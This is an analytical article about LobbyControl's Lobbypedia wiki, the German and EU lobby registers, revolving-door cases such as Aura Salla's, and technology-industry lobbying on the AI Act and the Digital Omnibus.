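# Lobbypedia: LobbyControl's wiki on lobbyists and its record of the technology industry

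## What Lobbypedia is and how its entries are made

Lobbypedia is a German-language online encyclopedia of lobbying. The Cologne campaign group LobbyControl launched it in October 2010 and still publishes it. Its entries cover companies, trade associations, lobbying agencies and individuals, including former ministers and civil servants who went to work for industry. It is a wiki, so its authors write and edit the pages in their browser.

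Readers can look up entries by subject or by name. According to the Grimme-Institut's *Grimme Online Award 2012* (2012), the booklet for a prize the site won that year, the pages fall into categories such as industries, lobbying methods, actors and political events. Theme portals gather the entries on one industry or subject. Since 2017, readers have also been able to search a database of donations to political parties. LobbyControl links to the wiki from its other publications. Its *Überblick Seitenwechsel unter Merkel*, a list of politicians and officials who took business jobs while Angela Merkel was chancellor, links names such as Michael Glos, a former economics minister, to Lobbypedia entries.

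### LobbyControl

Heidi Bank, Thomas Dürmeier and others founded LobbyControl in 2005 and at first worked from a kitchen table. LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2024/25* (2025), the annual report for its twentieth anniversary, lists its founding aims as opposing the lobbying power of companies and associations, informing the public about lobbyists, agencies and think tanks, and pushing for better laws. In *Mehr Transparenz wagen*, the former board member Dieter Plehwe (2023) recalled that many researchers took part.

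The group has grown since it started the wiki. Its income was about 154,000 euros in 2010. For 2024, LobbyControl's *About Us* page lists an income of 2.06 million euros, including 923,000 from membership fees, 739,000 from individual donors and 230,000 from foundations and other non-profits. LobbyControl took no money from companies or public institutions that year.

LobbyControl is also legally a lobbyist and is listed in the public register kept by the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. As of 4 July 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) for the group lists 8,590 members at the end of 2025, all private individuals. For 2025, it also lists between 410,001 and 420,000 euros of spending on lobbying and the equivalent of 2.82 full-time lobbying posts. The spending and staffing figures cover only lobbying, so they don't show what the wiki costs or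 how many people the group employs.

### Lobbying, the revolving door and the two registers

German law defines lobbying broadly. According to the *Handbuch Lobbyregister*, it covers any contact made to influence, directly or indirectly, how the Bundestag, its members and groups, or the federal government form views and make decisions. A carmaker's call to a ministry counts, and a charity's letter to members of parliament can too.

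The "revolving door" is the movement of people, in either direction, between public office and jobs representing private interests. Lobbypedia calls a person who has made such a move a *Seitenwechsler*, or "side-switcher".

The Bundestag lobby register has been in force since January 2022. People, companies and organisations must register if they contact members of the Bundestag or the government to influence political processes, or pay others to do so, once the activity passes a legal threshold and no exemption applies. Those who fail to register, or who make false, incomplete or late entries, can be fined up to 50,000 euros. Anyone can search the register. *Wegweiser Suchen und Finden im Lobbyregister*, the Bundestag's user guide, explains how to sort entries by money spent or by the number of legal changes each lobbyist wants to bring about or prevent.

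The EU Transparency Register, which the European Commission and the European Parliament have shared since 2011, serves a similar purpose in Brussels. Organisations declare their own spending in it, and others add up the declarations. The Brussels Times reported in *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (2026) that companies and sector organisations that each declared at least a million euros spent nearly 382 million in total, 50 per cent more than in 2020. That total came from a report, separate from Lobbypedia, by LobbyControl and the Brussels watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory.

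Lobbyists supply their own information to both registers, but other people write about them in Lobbypedia, so the wiki could exist before Germany had a mandatory register. LobbyControl had collected more than 8,700 signatures for such a register in 2009, but the Bundestag's petitions committee rejected the idea in December 2010, two months after the wiki went online. The law creating the register passed only in 2021. In its *Jahresbericht 2020/21* (2021), LobbyControl credited the law to its own pressure and to scandals around two conservative politicians, Philipp Amthor and Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg.

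### History and size of the wiki

Lobbypedia went online on 28 October 2010 with three theme portals. LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2010* (2011) lists their subjects as the finance lobby, Seitenwechsler (people who move between politics and lobbying), and the construction and property lobby, with a focus on Stuttgart 21, the disputed rebuilding of Stuttgart's main railway station. LobbyControl created a staff post for the project and named it as the main reason its spending rose from about 124,000 euros in 2009 to about 161,000 in 2010. At first, other publications cited the wiki only occasionally, and its pages rose slowly in Google's results.

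In June 2012, Lobbypedia won the Grimme Online Award, a German prize for quality in online publishing, in the category for knowledge and education. The jury named two LobbyControl staff members, Felix Kamella and Ulrich Müller, as the people behind the wiki. According to the netzpolitik.org post *Grimme Online Award 2012*, there were 1,900 proposals and 26 nominees for eight prizes. LobbyControl reported that the wiki gained a portal on lobbying in the EU and 203 new articles that year, or about four a week. Its annual reports for 2010, 2012 and 2017 don't give a total number of entries.

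By 2017 LobbyControl had 13 permanent employees, but none worked only on the wiki. LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2017* (2018) introduced Fabian Kaske, who was standing in for Kamella for a year, as the person responsible for Lobbypedia, the group's work on lobbying in schools and its website. The main addition that year was the party-donation database. The staff had compiled all large donations since 2000, more than 10,000 records, and added them to the wiki. According to LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2025/2026* (2026), they still enter the Bundestag's published figures by hand and have recently modernised the database.

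### How an entry comes about

In principle, anyone can write for Lobbypedia. The Grimme-Institut jury wrote in 2012 that the editorial team had developed elaborate rules to protect quality. Authors collect publicly available information, cite their sources and keep to a factual tone. The jury considered such rules essential for a wiki about money and power, and said that Lobbypedia did not publicly shame anyone.

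Lobbypedia was open to outside writers, but a few months after the launch LobbyControl was still looking for a dependable group of them and introducing them to the medium. In 2012 it thanked the volunteers who had worked on the wiki and the donors who had paid for it. Lobbypedia seems to have been run by a small editorial office with helpers, which fits its 2017 staffing of one employee with two other jobs. One person with that workload can hardly revisit every entry each time someone changes employer, so it is worth checking when an entry was last revised before relying on it.

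Authors correct a wiki page much as they write one, by changing the text and saving a new version. The Grimme jury described the rules for Lobbypedia's authors but no separate procedure for a person or company that disputes an entry. Complaints can go to LobbyControl, which publishes the site in its own name and is a registered association with an office in Cologne. German law also allows people to go to court over false statements of fact about them.

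### The comparison with Wikipedia

Lobbypedia is most useful where Wikipedia has no article. Within months of the launch, LobbyControl found that its most effective entries were those on people in finance who had no Wikipedia article and published no biography of their own. One was Helmut Bauer, who moved from BaFin, the federal financial regulator, to Deutsche Bank. Another was Gerhard Schleif, a former banker who until 2007 headed the Finanzagentur, the company that manages the federal government's borrowing. A banking supervisor who joins a large bank interests people who follow financial regulation, but may never become well known enough for a general encyclopedia.

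German-language Wikipedia covers a much broader range of subjects than Lobbypedia. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), it reached three million articles on 25 March 2025, and thousands of volunteers compile and check its content.

The more important difference from Wikipedia is who can edit. Anyone may change a Wikipedia article, including the press office of the company it describes. The journalist Marvin Oppong (2014) collected cases of covert public relations work in *Verdeckte PR in Wikipedia*, a study for the research foundation of the trade union IG Metall. In one case, someone using an internet address of the carmaker Daimler had deleted critical passages from the article on the company. When Oppong wrote about such influence for Spiegel Online, an "edit war" broke out over the Daimler article, with users repeatedly undoing one another's changes. According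 to the study's preface, the English-language Wikipedia had blocked more than 250 accounts over suspected paid editing.

In May 2012, after a competitor sued, the Higher Regional Court in Munich barred a company from repeating certain claims about frankincense products in a Wikipedia article. The judges reasoned that readers expect neutral research in such an encyclopedia, not advertising.

Oppong also described the opposite problem, that people harmed by a false statement in an article may struggle to get it corrected because other users can reverse even an accurate correction. Open editing therefore allows people to edit articles about themselves but does not ensure that the result will be fair to them.

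Some wikis restrict who can write for them. Powerbase's *Getting involved* says that contributors to the English-language investigative wiki must apply with their real names and wait for approval, because its operators want to keep some editorial control and prevent vandalism. Lobbypedia, as the Grimme jury found it in 2012, was between Powerbase and a fully open wiki, with participation open in principle and an editorial team setting the terms. This gives the team a basis for resisting a company's attempts to clean up its own entry, but it also leaves the final decision to one organisation.

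### The objection that the publisher campaigns

LobbyControl campaigns on some of the subjects its wiki covers. Its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register lists eleven changes to law or policy that it is lobbying for or against. One concerns the cooling-off period, the time after leaving office during which the government may bar a former minister from certain jobs. LobbyControl wants to raise the maximum from 18 months to 36 and add penalties for breaches, and every well-documented Seitenwechsler (a person who moves between politics and lobbying) in the wiki could be used to support that demand. The wiki also covers technology companies, and in June 2025 LobbyControl took more than 116,000 signatures to Brussels in support of breaking up Google.

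A critic could accept that every sentence in an entry is true and still object to the choice of entries. There is some evidence that the wiki's coverage follows LobbyControl's campaigns. In 2012 the group gathered signatures for stricter disclosure of what members of parliament earn on the side. That year it also cited the side income of Peer Steinbrück, the Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor, as an example of the topical information in Lobbypedia. This suggests that campaigners and wiki authors were working from the same agenda rather than out of loyalty to one party, since LobbyControl directed its sharpest criticism in that debate at the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats for blocking reform.

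LobbyControl is open about its position and has from the start called Lobbypedia a *lobbykritisch* encyclopedia, one that is critical of lobbying. Its main safeguards are the requirement for sources, which lets readers check a claim without trusting the publisher, and its rules on money. LobbyControl refuses donations from companies, and in its 2017 report it undertook to name institutional donors from 100 euros upwards and private donors above 10,000 euros. These rules protect the wiki against companies buying kinder entries, but they do less to limit influence from like-minded groups. One of the larger sums in 2017, 80,000 euros, came from Campact, a campaign organisation.

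Neither safeguard governs whom the authors write about. The Grimme jury, which admired the site, called the collection careful but not complete. A company's absence from Lobbypedia is therefore not evidence that it does not lobby, and a count of entries by industry would reflect LobbyControl's priorities as much as the industries themselves.

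## How the wiki records moves between government and industry

Lobbypedia records a move between government and industry under the name of the person who made it, and also keeps a list of these Seitenwechsler ("side-switchers"). The number of Seitenwechsler depends on which offices and jobs an author counts.

### Who counts as a Seitenwechsler

LobbyControl's *Überblick*, the list of moves from the Merkel years, has 21 cases from 2005 to 2014. It includes only people who had served at federal level as chancellor, minister, state secretary (the rank below minister) or head of a ministry department, and whose new post was potentially a lobbying job or suggested a conflict of interest. It leaves out moves from industry into government, as well as moves by ordinary members of parliament, staff below head of department and politicians from the sixteen federal states. All 21 names link to Lobbypedia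 entries, and LobbyControl refers readers to a longer list in the wiki for other cases, such as those from the states.

The party totals depend heavily on the dates. The list is based on when each person took the new job, so it includes nine people who left office in 2005, around the end of Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens.

| Party | On the list | Left office in 2005 | Left office later |
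|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Greens | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Christian Democrats (CDU) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Christian Social Union (CSU) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No party | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 9 | 12 |

Schröder, one of the nine, became chairman of the supervisory board of the Nord Stream pipeline consortium in 2006. Counting only people who had held office under Merkel gives twelve cases, with no Greens and with the CDU and CSU in the lead.

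The total also counts only the people listed at one point in 2014. Ronald Pofalla, who had run Merkel's Chancellery, is on the list with a question mark after his new job as chief lobbyist of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, because he had not yet started. Dirk Niebel, a former development minister, is not on the list, although by July of that year LobbyControl was criticising his plan to work for the arms maker Rheinmetall.

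Eleven of the 21 were state secretaries. Five people went to transport companies or carmakers, four to banks, investors or insurers, and three to consultancies. Few went to technology companies. Otto Schily, a former interior minister, became a shareholder and supervisory board member of Safe ID Solutions, and Volker Halsch, from the finance ministry, joined the management of a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary. Only Rainer Baake moved to an environmental group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe. LobbyControl concludes that the overwhelming majority of Seitenwechsler go to business, which is true of the people it counted. But the list doesn't count the senior officials who left government in those years and did something else, so it can't show how common such moves were.

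### The case for a three-year wait

LobbyControl's position paper *Nach Niebel, Pofalla, Klaeden* (2014) covers the risks these moves pose to democracy, some of which arise before a politician leaves office and some afterwards. The group set aside the question of whether the moves are honourable.

A minister who hopes to work in an industry later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody has offered a job. The risk grows once negotiations start. According to LobbyControl, Eckart von Klaeden negotiated with the carmaker Daimler while he was a minister of state in the Chancellery. Trading a decision for a job would be criminal corruption, but it is very hard to prove, so LobbyControl sees a waiting period as a way to prevent it. LobbyControl also argues that even the appearance of a reward harms democracy.

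The new employer gains the politician's contacts and inside knowledge. These can be useful well beyond the politician's old portfolio, since a former minister knows how government works and whom to call in other ministries. Large companies and associations can afford to hire such people more easily than other groups, so hiring them tends to widen existing differences in power. LobbyControl therefore wanted to rule out every lobbying job during the waiting period, including those unrelated to the person's former responsibilities.

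The government was then considering a twelve-month wait, only for clear conflicts of interest. LobbyControl asked for three years. It argued that after one year a former minister's contacts are often still current and many bills and procurement decisions are unfinished, while after three years inside information has usually lost its value. A long wait also makes a future job less tempting. The group conceded that a company could still reward a minister years later, or in some other form.

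The dates on the Merkel-era list give some idea of how much the length of a waiting period would matter. All 21 people took their new jobs within three years of leaving office. Matthias von Randow left the transport ministry in October 2008 and was Air Berlin's chief lobbyist by January 2009, so even a short waiting period could have delayed that move. Walther Otremba left the economics ministry in March 2011 and became chairman of an association of postal companies in December 2012, after an 18-month waiting period would have ended.

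### The rules in Germany and the EU

Germany introduced a cooling-off period for ministers in July 2015 by amending the Federal Ministers Act. Ministers and parliamentary state secretaries must notify the government in writing if they plan to take a job outside the public service within 18 months of leaving office. The government can forbid the job, wholly or in part, if it could harm the public interest, for example because it concerns matters the minister dealt with in office. A ban should normally last no more than a year, but can last up to 18 months in serious cases. An advisory panel makes a recommendation, which the government publishes with its decision. The former minister receives a transitional allowance during a ban.

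The Act has no penalty for a former minister who ignores the rules. In July 2026, LobbyControl was lobbying to change both this and the 18-month maximum.

A separate law covers career officials. LobbyControl pointed out in 2014 that federal civil servants must report new jobs to their former office for three to five years after leaving, and that the office can forbid a job that could harm official interests. A head of department can therefore face scrutiny for longer than the minister above them.

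Former members of the European Commission must notify it of new jobs for two years after leaving office, and former presidents for three. During that time they may not lobby the Commission on matters from their old portfolio. The Commission itself decides whether a job is acceptable, and consults an independent ethics committee if the job is related to the portfolio. The EU's Court of Justice can take away pension rights for a breach of a commissioner's duties.

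A former commissioner can start work well before the two-year period of scrutiny ends. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for much of the EU's digital legislation, left in September 2024. On 16 January 2025 the Commission cleared him to join Bank of America's Global Advisory Council, according to Brussels Signal's *Former EC tech chief Thierry Breton gets top lobbying job* (2025). Breton said the role was mainly consultative, with three meetings a year on economic and geopolitical issues. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked, "How is this not a lobbying gig?" The answer depends on whether advising a bank about politics counts as lobbying when the adviser does not contact officials on the bank's behalf.

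Ordinary EU staff need permission for any new job within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can refuse it or attach conditions. Refusals are rare. Corporate Europe Observatory's *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020) gives the Commission's figures for 2019: it approved 363 requests from departing officials and rejected three. It also approved 594 requests from officials who wanted to work elsewhere during unpaid leave and rejected three, for an overall rejection rate of 0.62 per cent. The group, which campaigns with LobbyControl, acknowledged that many of these jobs were probably harmless, and the rate does not show how many approvals came with conditions.

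### Freedom of occupation and the evidence on influence

In 2015, Göttrik Wewer objected that a cooling-off period stops people from taking lawful work, pointing to the freedom to choose one's occupation, which Article 12 of Germany's constitution protects. The objection is strongest against LobbyControl's proposal to bar all lobbying jobs, because a former minister might then have to turn down work that has nothing to do with any decision they made. It is weaker against the German law, under which the government must look at each case and the former minister receives an allowance.

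The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, also treats the right to work as a fundamental right. The Ombudsman weighs it against the risks that a move will conflict with the Commission's interests, that confidential information will leak, and that former staff will use their friendships with colleagues to lobby. Hiring from business can also benefit the civil service by bringing in up-to-date technical knowledge. Even so, the Ombudsman urged the Commission in 2022 to be bolder in imposing restrictions and temporary bans (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

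The value of such restrictions depends partly on whether personal links give companies influence. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists in the United States who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists brought in fell by 24 per cent. Their knowledge of policy had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

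That result supports LobbyControl's view that contacts are a large part of what companies buy. It doesn't show that the contacts changed any law, since clients can pay for access that achieves little. It also concerns former congressional staff in Washington. Researchers can't run a similar test on the 21 people on the Merkel-era list because Germany's lobby register was introduced too late.

Some scholars put less weight on proving an effect in each case. Ralf Kölbel, in *„Revolving Doors“ als institutionelle Korruption im legislatorischen Feld*, treats revolving doors in lawmaking as institutional corruption, which usually means influence that undermines an institution's purpose, even when it is legal. On that view, a lawful, properly declared move can still be a problem, which is close to LobbyControl's concern about appearances. Critics of cooling-off periods can reply that appearances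 are a weak reason to keep someone out of a job.

### Aura Salla

The Finnish politician Aura Salla has moved in both directions. She spent more than five years at the European Commission, first in the office of its vice-president Jyrki Katainen and later at two of its internal advisory services. In her last post there, she advised on cybersecurity, disinformation and election interference, all subjects of interest to Facebook. She left in February 2020.

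On 31 March 2020 Salla told the Commission that she wanted to become Facebook's head of EU affairs. She announced the job publicly on 6 May, and the Commission approved it with conditions on 13 May. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, she could have no professional contact with her former service on Facebook's behalf for six months, and for a year she could not lobby the Commission on matters related to her last three years of work there. She was also barred from using confidential information.

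Corporate Europe Observatory objected that Salla could still advise colleagues on whom to lobby and how, and that nobody could check how she used her knowledge. Facebook replied that she was doing her job "in strict compliance" with the Commission's decision. The company often hired people with similar backgrounds. Four of the seven Facebook lobbyists who then held European Parliament passes had worked for EU institutions or for member states' missions to the EU.

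Salla led the lobbying team at Meta, Facebook's parent company, until April 2023. Euronews (2024) described her as having been "the face of Facebook in Brussels" while the EU was writing new laws on digital markets and services. In 2024 she won a seat in the European Parliament, where she sits with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group.

The dispute began on 11 February 2026, when news came out that Salla would be a rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to amend EU digital laws. A rapporteur drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiations. Two weeks later, LobbyControl and six other organisations, including Transparency International EU and Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote to the industry committee's coordinators asking them to withdraw the appointment.

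Pia Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) published the letter in *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. The signatories argued that Salla had lobbied for Meta on EU privacy rules and would now help rewrite them, while many of her former colleagues still lobbied members of Parliament. They noted that she had held lobby meetings with Meta in September 2024 and January 2025. They added that Meta had a large stake in the outcome because regulators had fined it 2.6 billion euros over five years for breaking the EU's data protection law.

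They also accused Salla of failing to declare her work at Meta as a potential conflict of interest. The form that Salla (2026) submitted, *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest*, offers a choice between being aware of a conflict and not being aware of one. The accusation therefore depends on whether a job that ended almost three years earlier is still a conflict. Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reported an interview in which Salla denied any bias and said she had filed her transparency declarations correctly.

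Other members of Parliament disagreed about the appointment. In The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, the Belgian Green Sara Matthieu called it unacceptable. Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian centrist and vice-chair of the committee, wanted "extra vigilance" but thought Salla's inside knowledge of the platforms could help Parliament regulate them. He also pointed out that other members would debate and amend the text. Salla told the newspaper that she wanted clear, workable rules that supported competitiveness and protected people's rights.

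LobbyControl asked Parliament to give the file to someone other than Salla. A longer waiting period for people leaving office would not have prevented her appointment, because she was moving from industry into politics and voters had elected her. In a March newsletter, reproduced in Aktion Freiheit statt Angst's *Putting US tech companies in their place* (2026), LobbyControl also called for clear rules on moves between politics and business.

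In October 2026 Salla was still in charge of the file, together with the Estonian Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, as Anna Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The two were working through more than 1,500 amendments and aimed to have Parliament's position ready by February. Kaljurand said she would not compromise on data protection, while Salla called for "a real deregulation agenda" and argued that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data. Her position is common in her party group and among European businesses, so it is weak evidence of Meta's influence on her.

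On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations on the package after disputes within the EPP.

### Technology cases outside the list's criteria

Several other technology cases would not have met the criteria for LobbyControl's list, whatever years it covered. Reinald Krüger, for example, was a head of unit in the Commission department for communications networks, where his work included regulating telecoms markets. In 2018 he took unpaid leave instead of resigning and became public policy development director at the telecoms company Vodafone. EU staff can extend such leave for up to twelve years and then have a right to return to a post of the same grade.

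The Commission allowed the move on condition that Krüger did not lobby its staff where this could create a conflict of interest, did not work on his old files and had no professional contact with his former department for a year. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, journalists at netzpolitik.org found that he had met former colleagues at events in Brussels, Lisbon and Riga. The Commission replied that this would have been a problem only if he had organised the events. It refused to release documents that could have settled the point, and the European Ombudsman ruled the refusal maladministration. Vodafone said Krüger worked on Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Pacific, did not represent the company to the EU, and was subject to the Commission's conditions.

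Julia Reuss ran the office of Dorothee Bär, the minister of state for digital affairs in Merkel's Chancellery, before taking a senior policy job at Facebook. An office manager can know as much about a minister's contacts and plans as a head of department does, but the post ranks too low for LobbyControl's list. The 2015 cooling-off rules don't cover it either, because they apply only to ministers and parliamentary state secretaries.

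The affair over Augustus Intelligence, a New York AI start-up, involved a politician who stayed in office. In June 2020 Der Spiegel reported that Philipp Amthor, a CDU member of the Bundestag, had approached the economics ministry on the company's behalf while he held share options in it. Amthor called his work for the company a mistake and said he had ended it. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a former defence minister, also had ties to the firm. A cooling-off period would not have affected Amthor because he had no government office to leave. He was subject to the rules on what members of parliament may earn on the side and must disclose.

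## What the wiki adds on technology companies, and its use in reporting on AI policy

A reporter looking into a technology company's lobbying in Germany can start with the Bundestag lobby register, then turn to Lobbypedia for history and personal connections. How much Lobbypedia adds varies by company, since an entry exists only if somebody has written it.

### Technology companies in the lobby register

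The large American platforms Google and Meta registered in February 2022, a month after the register opened, according to Lobbyregister's *Google Germany GmbH* (2026) and Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026). Companies that mainly develop AI registered later. Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer of language models, registered in August 2023, according to Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026), and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in April 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026). Lobbyregister's *Bitkom e.V.* (2026), the record for the trade association of Germany's digital industry, is by far the longest of the five.

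| Organisation | First registered | Latest update | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | 18 February 2022 | 22 June 2026 | 148 pages |
| Google Germany | 25 February 2022 | 30 June 2026 | 16 pages |
| Facebook Germany (Meta) | 28 February 2022 | 29 June 2026 | 12 pages |
| Aleph Alpha | 17 August 2023 | 31 July 2026 | 5 pages |
| OpenAI Ireland | 12 April 2024 | 5 August 2026 | 4 pages |

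Page counts are only a rough guide to activity, but Bitkom's 148 pages are consistent with its role as a trade association, which takes positions on many laws for its members. OpenAI registered a month after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, but it could have spoken to German officials earlier without registering, as long as it stayed below the legal threshold.

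The register is organized by legal entity, which can make a company harder to find. OpenAI registered through its Irish subsidiary, and Meta's record is still under the name Facebook Germany. An encyclopedia can list a company's subsidiaries, its lobbyists and the associations it belongs to under the name readers know.

Lobbypedia is probably least useful on new AI companies. Its authors work from published material, and young companies have few past campaigns or former lobbyists to write about. Their lobbying is also changing quickly. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) reported that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were stepping up efforts to win over officials in Europe and the United States. OpenAI had just published a 13-page paper on industrial policy that called for new taxation and wider safety nets. An entry written when OpenAI first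 registered in Germany would not cover these developments.

### Bitkom's register entry

According to its *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025), Bitkom pools its members' knowledge and interests, adds its own empirical research, and presents the resulting positions to politicians in Germany and the EU, to companies and to the public.

In the register, Bitkom declared lobbying costs of between 5.15 and 5.16 million euros for 2025 and the equivalent of 24.32 full-time lobbying posts. For 2024 it had declared between 4.98 and 4.99 million euros and 25.27 posts. Its spending rose by about 3 per cent while its lobbying staff shrank by nearly 4 per cent. Higher pay, more events or more outside help could each explain the difference, but the totals don't show which. Bitkom spent about twelve times as much on lobbying in 2025 as LobbyControl and had almost nine times the lobbying staff.

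Lobbyists must also list the laws and policies they want to influence. One such listing, Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung (AI Act)* (2026), comes from eco, the association of the internet industry. It argues that the AI Act's success will depend partly on how governments implement it. The association wants them to leave room for innovation, ensure equal competitive conditions across Europe and apply the law uniformly, which it considers essential for reducing uncertainty. It first listed the subject in June 2024, before the Act entered into force. A reporter can quote the listing as eco's own position and compare it with what the German government later does.

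The register has less on people and almost nothing on the past. Since 2024, organisations have had to state whether their named lobbyists held certain federal posts in the previous five years, but the register does not record full careers. A reporter looking for what Bitkom argued while the EU negotiated its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), between 2012 and 2016, will find nothing from those years because the register did not yet exist. The spending figures also would not show that an association's board member advises a think tank.

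A wiki entry on Bitkom can cover these subjects. It can describe an old campaign, list a lobbyist's successive jobs with links to the entry on each employer, and include criticism that the association would leave out of its own description. But on current spending and staffing, it can do little more than copy the register, and the copy is out of date as soon as Bitkom files new figures.

Reporters can combine the two kinds of information without the wiki. In abgeordnetenwatch's *So tarnt sich die Lobby als Verbraucherschutz*, published in November 2026, Lisa Wölfl investigated the Consumer Choice Center, an American group that campaigns against regulation. The group had entered the German register in April, declaring among other things that it opposed a sugar tax and bans on flavoured vapes. The month before, it had hired Jens Teutrine, a former Free Democrat member of the Bundestag who had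 worked on health policy, to lead its work in the German-speaking countries. Wölfl also reported that the group had received donations from tobacco companies in its early years, and described its links to a supposed grassroots movement of people who use nicotine pouches. An encyclopedia of lobbying can keep this kind of background available after news coverage ends.

Some AI lobbying falls outside both European registers. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* describes Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees founded in the summer of 2025. Its founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They took their strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which had paid for attack advertising and supported opponents of politicians who favoured regulation. On their own,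 OpenAI's four pages in the German register give a very incomplete picture of the political activity around the company.

### Few citations of the wiki

Articles on the AI Act, its code of practice for general-purpose models and the Digital Omnibus mostly cite the studies that LobbyControl publishes with Corporate Europe Observatory. It is hard to find a journalist, researcher or parliamentary author who credits Lobbypedia for a fact on these subjects, so there is no set of cited facts to check against other sources.

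News coverage partly explains this. Editors can run a story about a study the morning it is published because it has a new number to report, but they have no reason to cover an encyclopedia entry that has grown over ten years on any particular day. *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* (Eydlin, 2026) reported the two groups' total of 382 million euros for corporate lobbying in the EU, with technology and finance as the biggest spenders.

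Citations probably also undercount the wiki's use. A careful reporter who finds a lobbyist's former job in Lobbypedia will check the source in the footnote and cite that source instead. Published articles don't show how often this happens, so they can't establish that the wiki is influential or that journalists ignore it.

### The 151-million-euro figure

The two groups' most quoted number on the technology industry comes from 2025. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* puts the industry's spending on lobbying the EU, by their calculation, at 151 million euros a year, 33.6 per cent more than in 2023. That implies about 113 million euros in 2023. They also counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists.

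The groups added up the lobbying spending that companies and associations had declared in the EU Transparency Register. Organisations declare their spending there as a band, which is wide for the largest spenders. LobbyFacts' page *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, based on register data, lists Meta's declared spending for 2023 as between 9,000,000 and 9,999,999 euros. It also lists 41 lobbyists, equivalent to 18.45 full-time posts, and 222 high-level meetings with the Commission. The AI Act was among the laws Meta wanted to influence.

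Meta's true spending that year could have been anywhere in a band almost a million euros wide, while Bitkom's band in the German register is only 10,000 euros wide. Adding many EU declarations together reduces the percentage uncertainty of the total, because errors in different directions partly cancel out. But 151 million is still an estimate, and the decimal in "33.6 per cent" suggests more precision than the bands allow.

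Self-declaration is a bigger problem than the width of the bands, because a company that leaves out a consultancy contract or some of its staff costs makes the total too low. Spending can also appear to grow when companies start declaring more fully. Lobbying probably did expand, because an increase of a third in two years is large, but the exact rate is less certain. Dividing the technology figure by the later study's 382 million euros would not give the industry's share of all lobbying, because the two totals cover different years and different sets of organisations.

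### The studies of the Digital Omnibus

In January 2026 the two groups moved from measuring the amount of lobbying to examining its results. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals with what technology companies had asked for.

One of the proposals concerned the definition of personal data. The GDPR protects information about a person whom someone can identify. The Commission wanted protection to depend more on whether the company holding the data could identify the person. LobbyControl objected that companies would have great leeway to decide that the law did not apply to them, and that they could sell the data to a broker who could identify the people in it. The group argued that the change would severely narrow the law even without such sales.

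A match between a company's request and a proposal is evidence of influence, but officials can reach the same position for other reasons. On personal data, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in September 2025 that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, so the Commission could cite case law as well as industry demands. A match would be stronger evidence if the proposal repeated a company's unusual wording, or if officials changed a draft soon after meeting the company.

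The study also covered contacts in the European Parliament. According to The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more meetings with far-right groups in the period before the Commission published its package. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* set out the two groups' allegations alongside companies' responses.

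The second study covers the negotiations over the package among member states' governments in the Council. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, which Duffy (2026) wrote with Bram Vranken, begins with a previously unpublished email from March 2026. Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals, and he wrote to ask a Danish official for time to discuss it.

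Cyprus was then chairing the Council's negotiations, and a group of governments was trying to undo the proposals that privacy advocates disliked most. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems had called the package the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years, and 127 organisations had criticised it in an open letter. Ireland took over the chair in July. About seven months after Ruby's email, the governments agreed on a text. According to Duffy, it restored many of the disputed proposals with German support and further weakened some of the remaining safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), its announcement of 21 October, describes the text as simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting.

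The email shows that Meta was following the negotiations closely and had a contact it could ask. It doesn't show that the Danish official agreed to talk or that Denmark then changed its position. The case for influence depends more on the overlap between the companies' arguments and the final text, so it has the same weakness as the January comparison.

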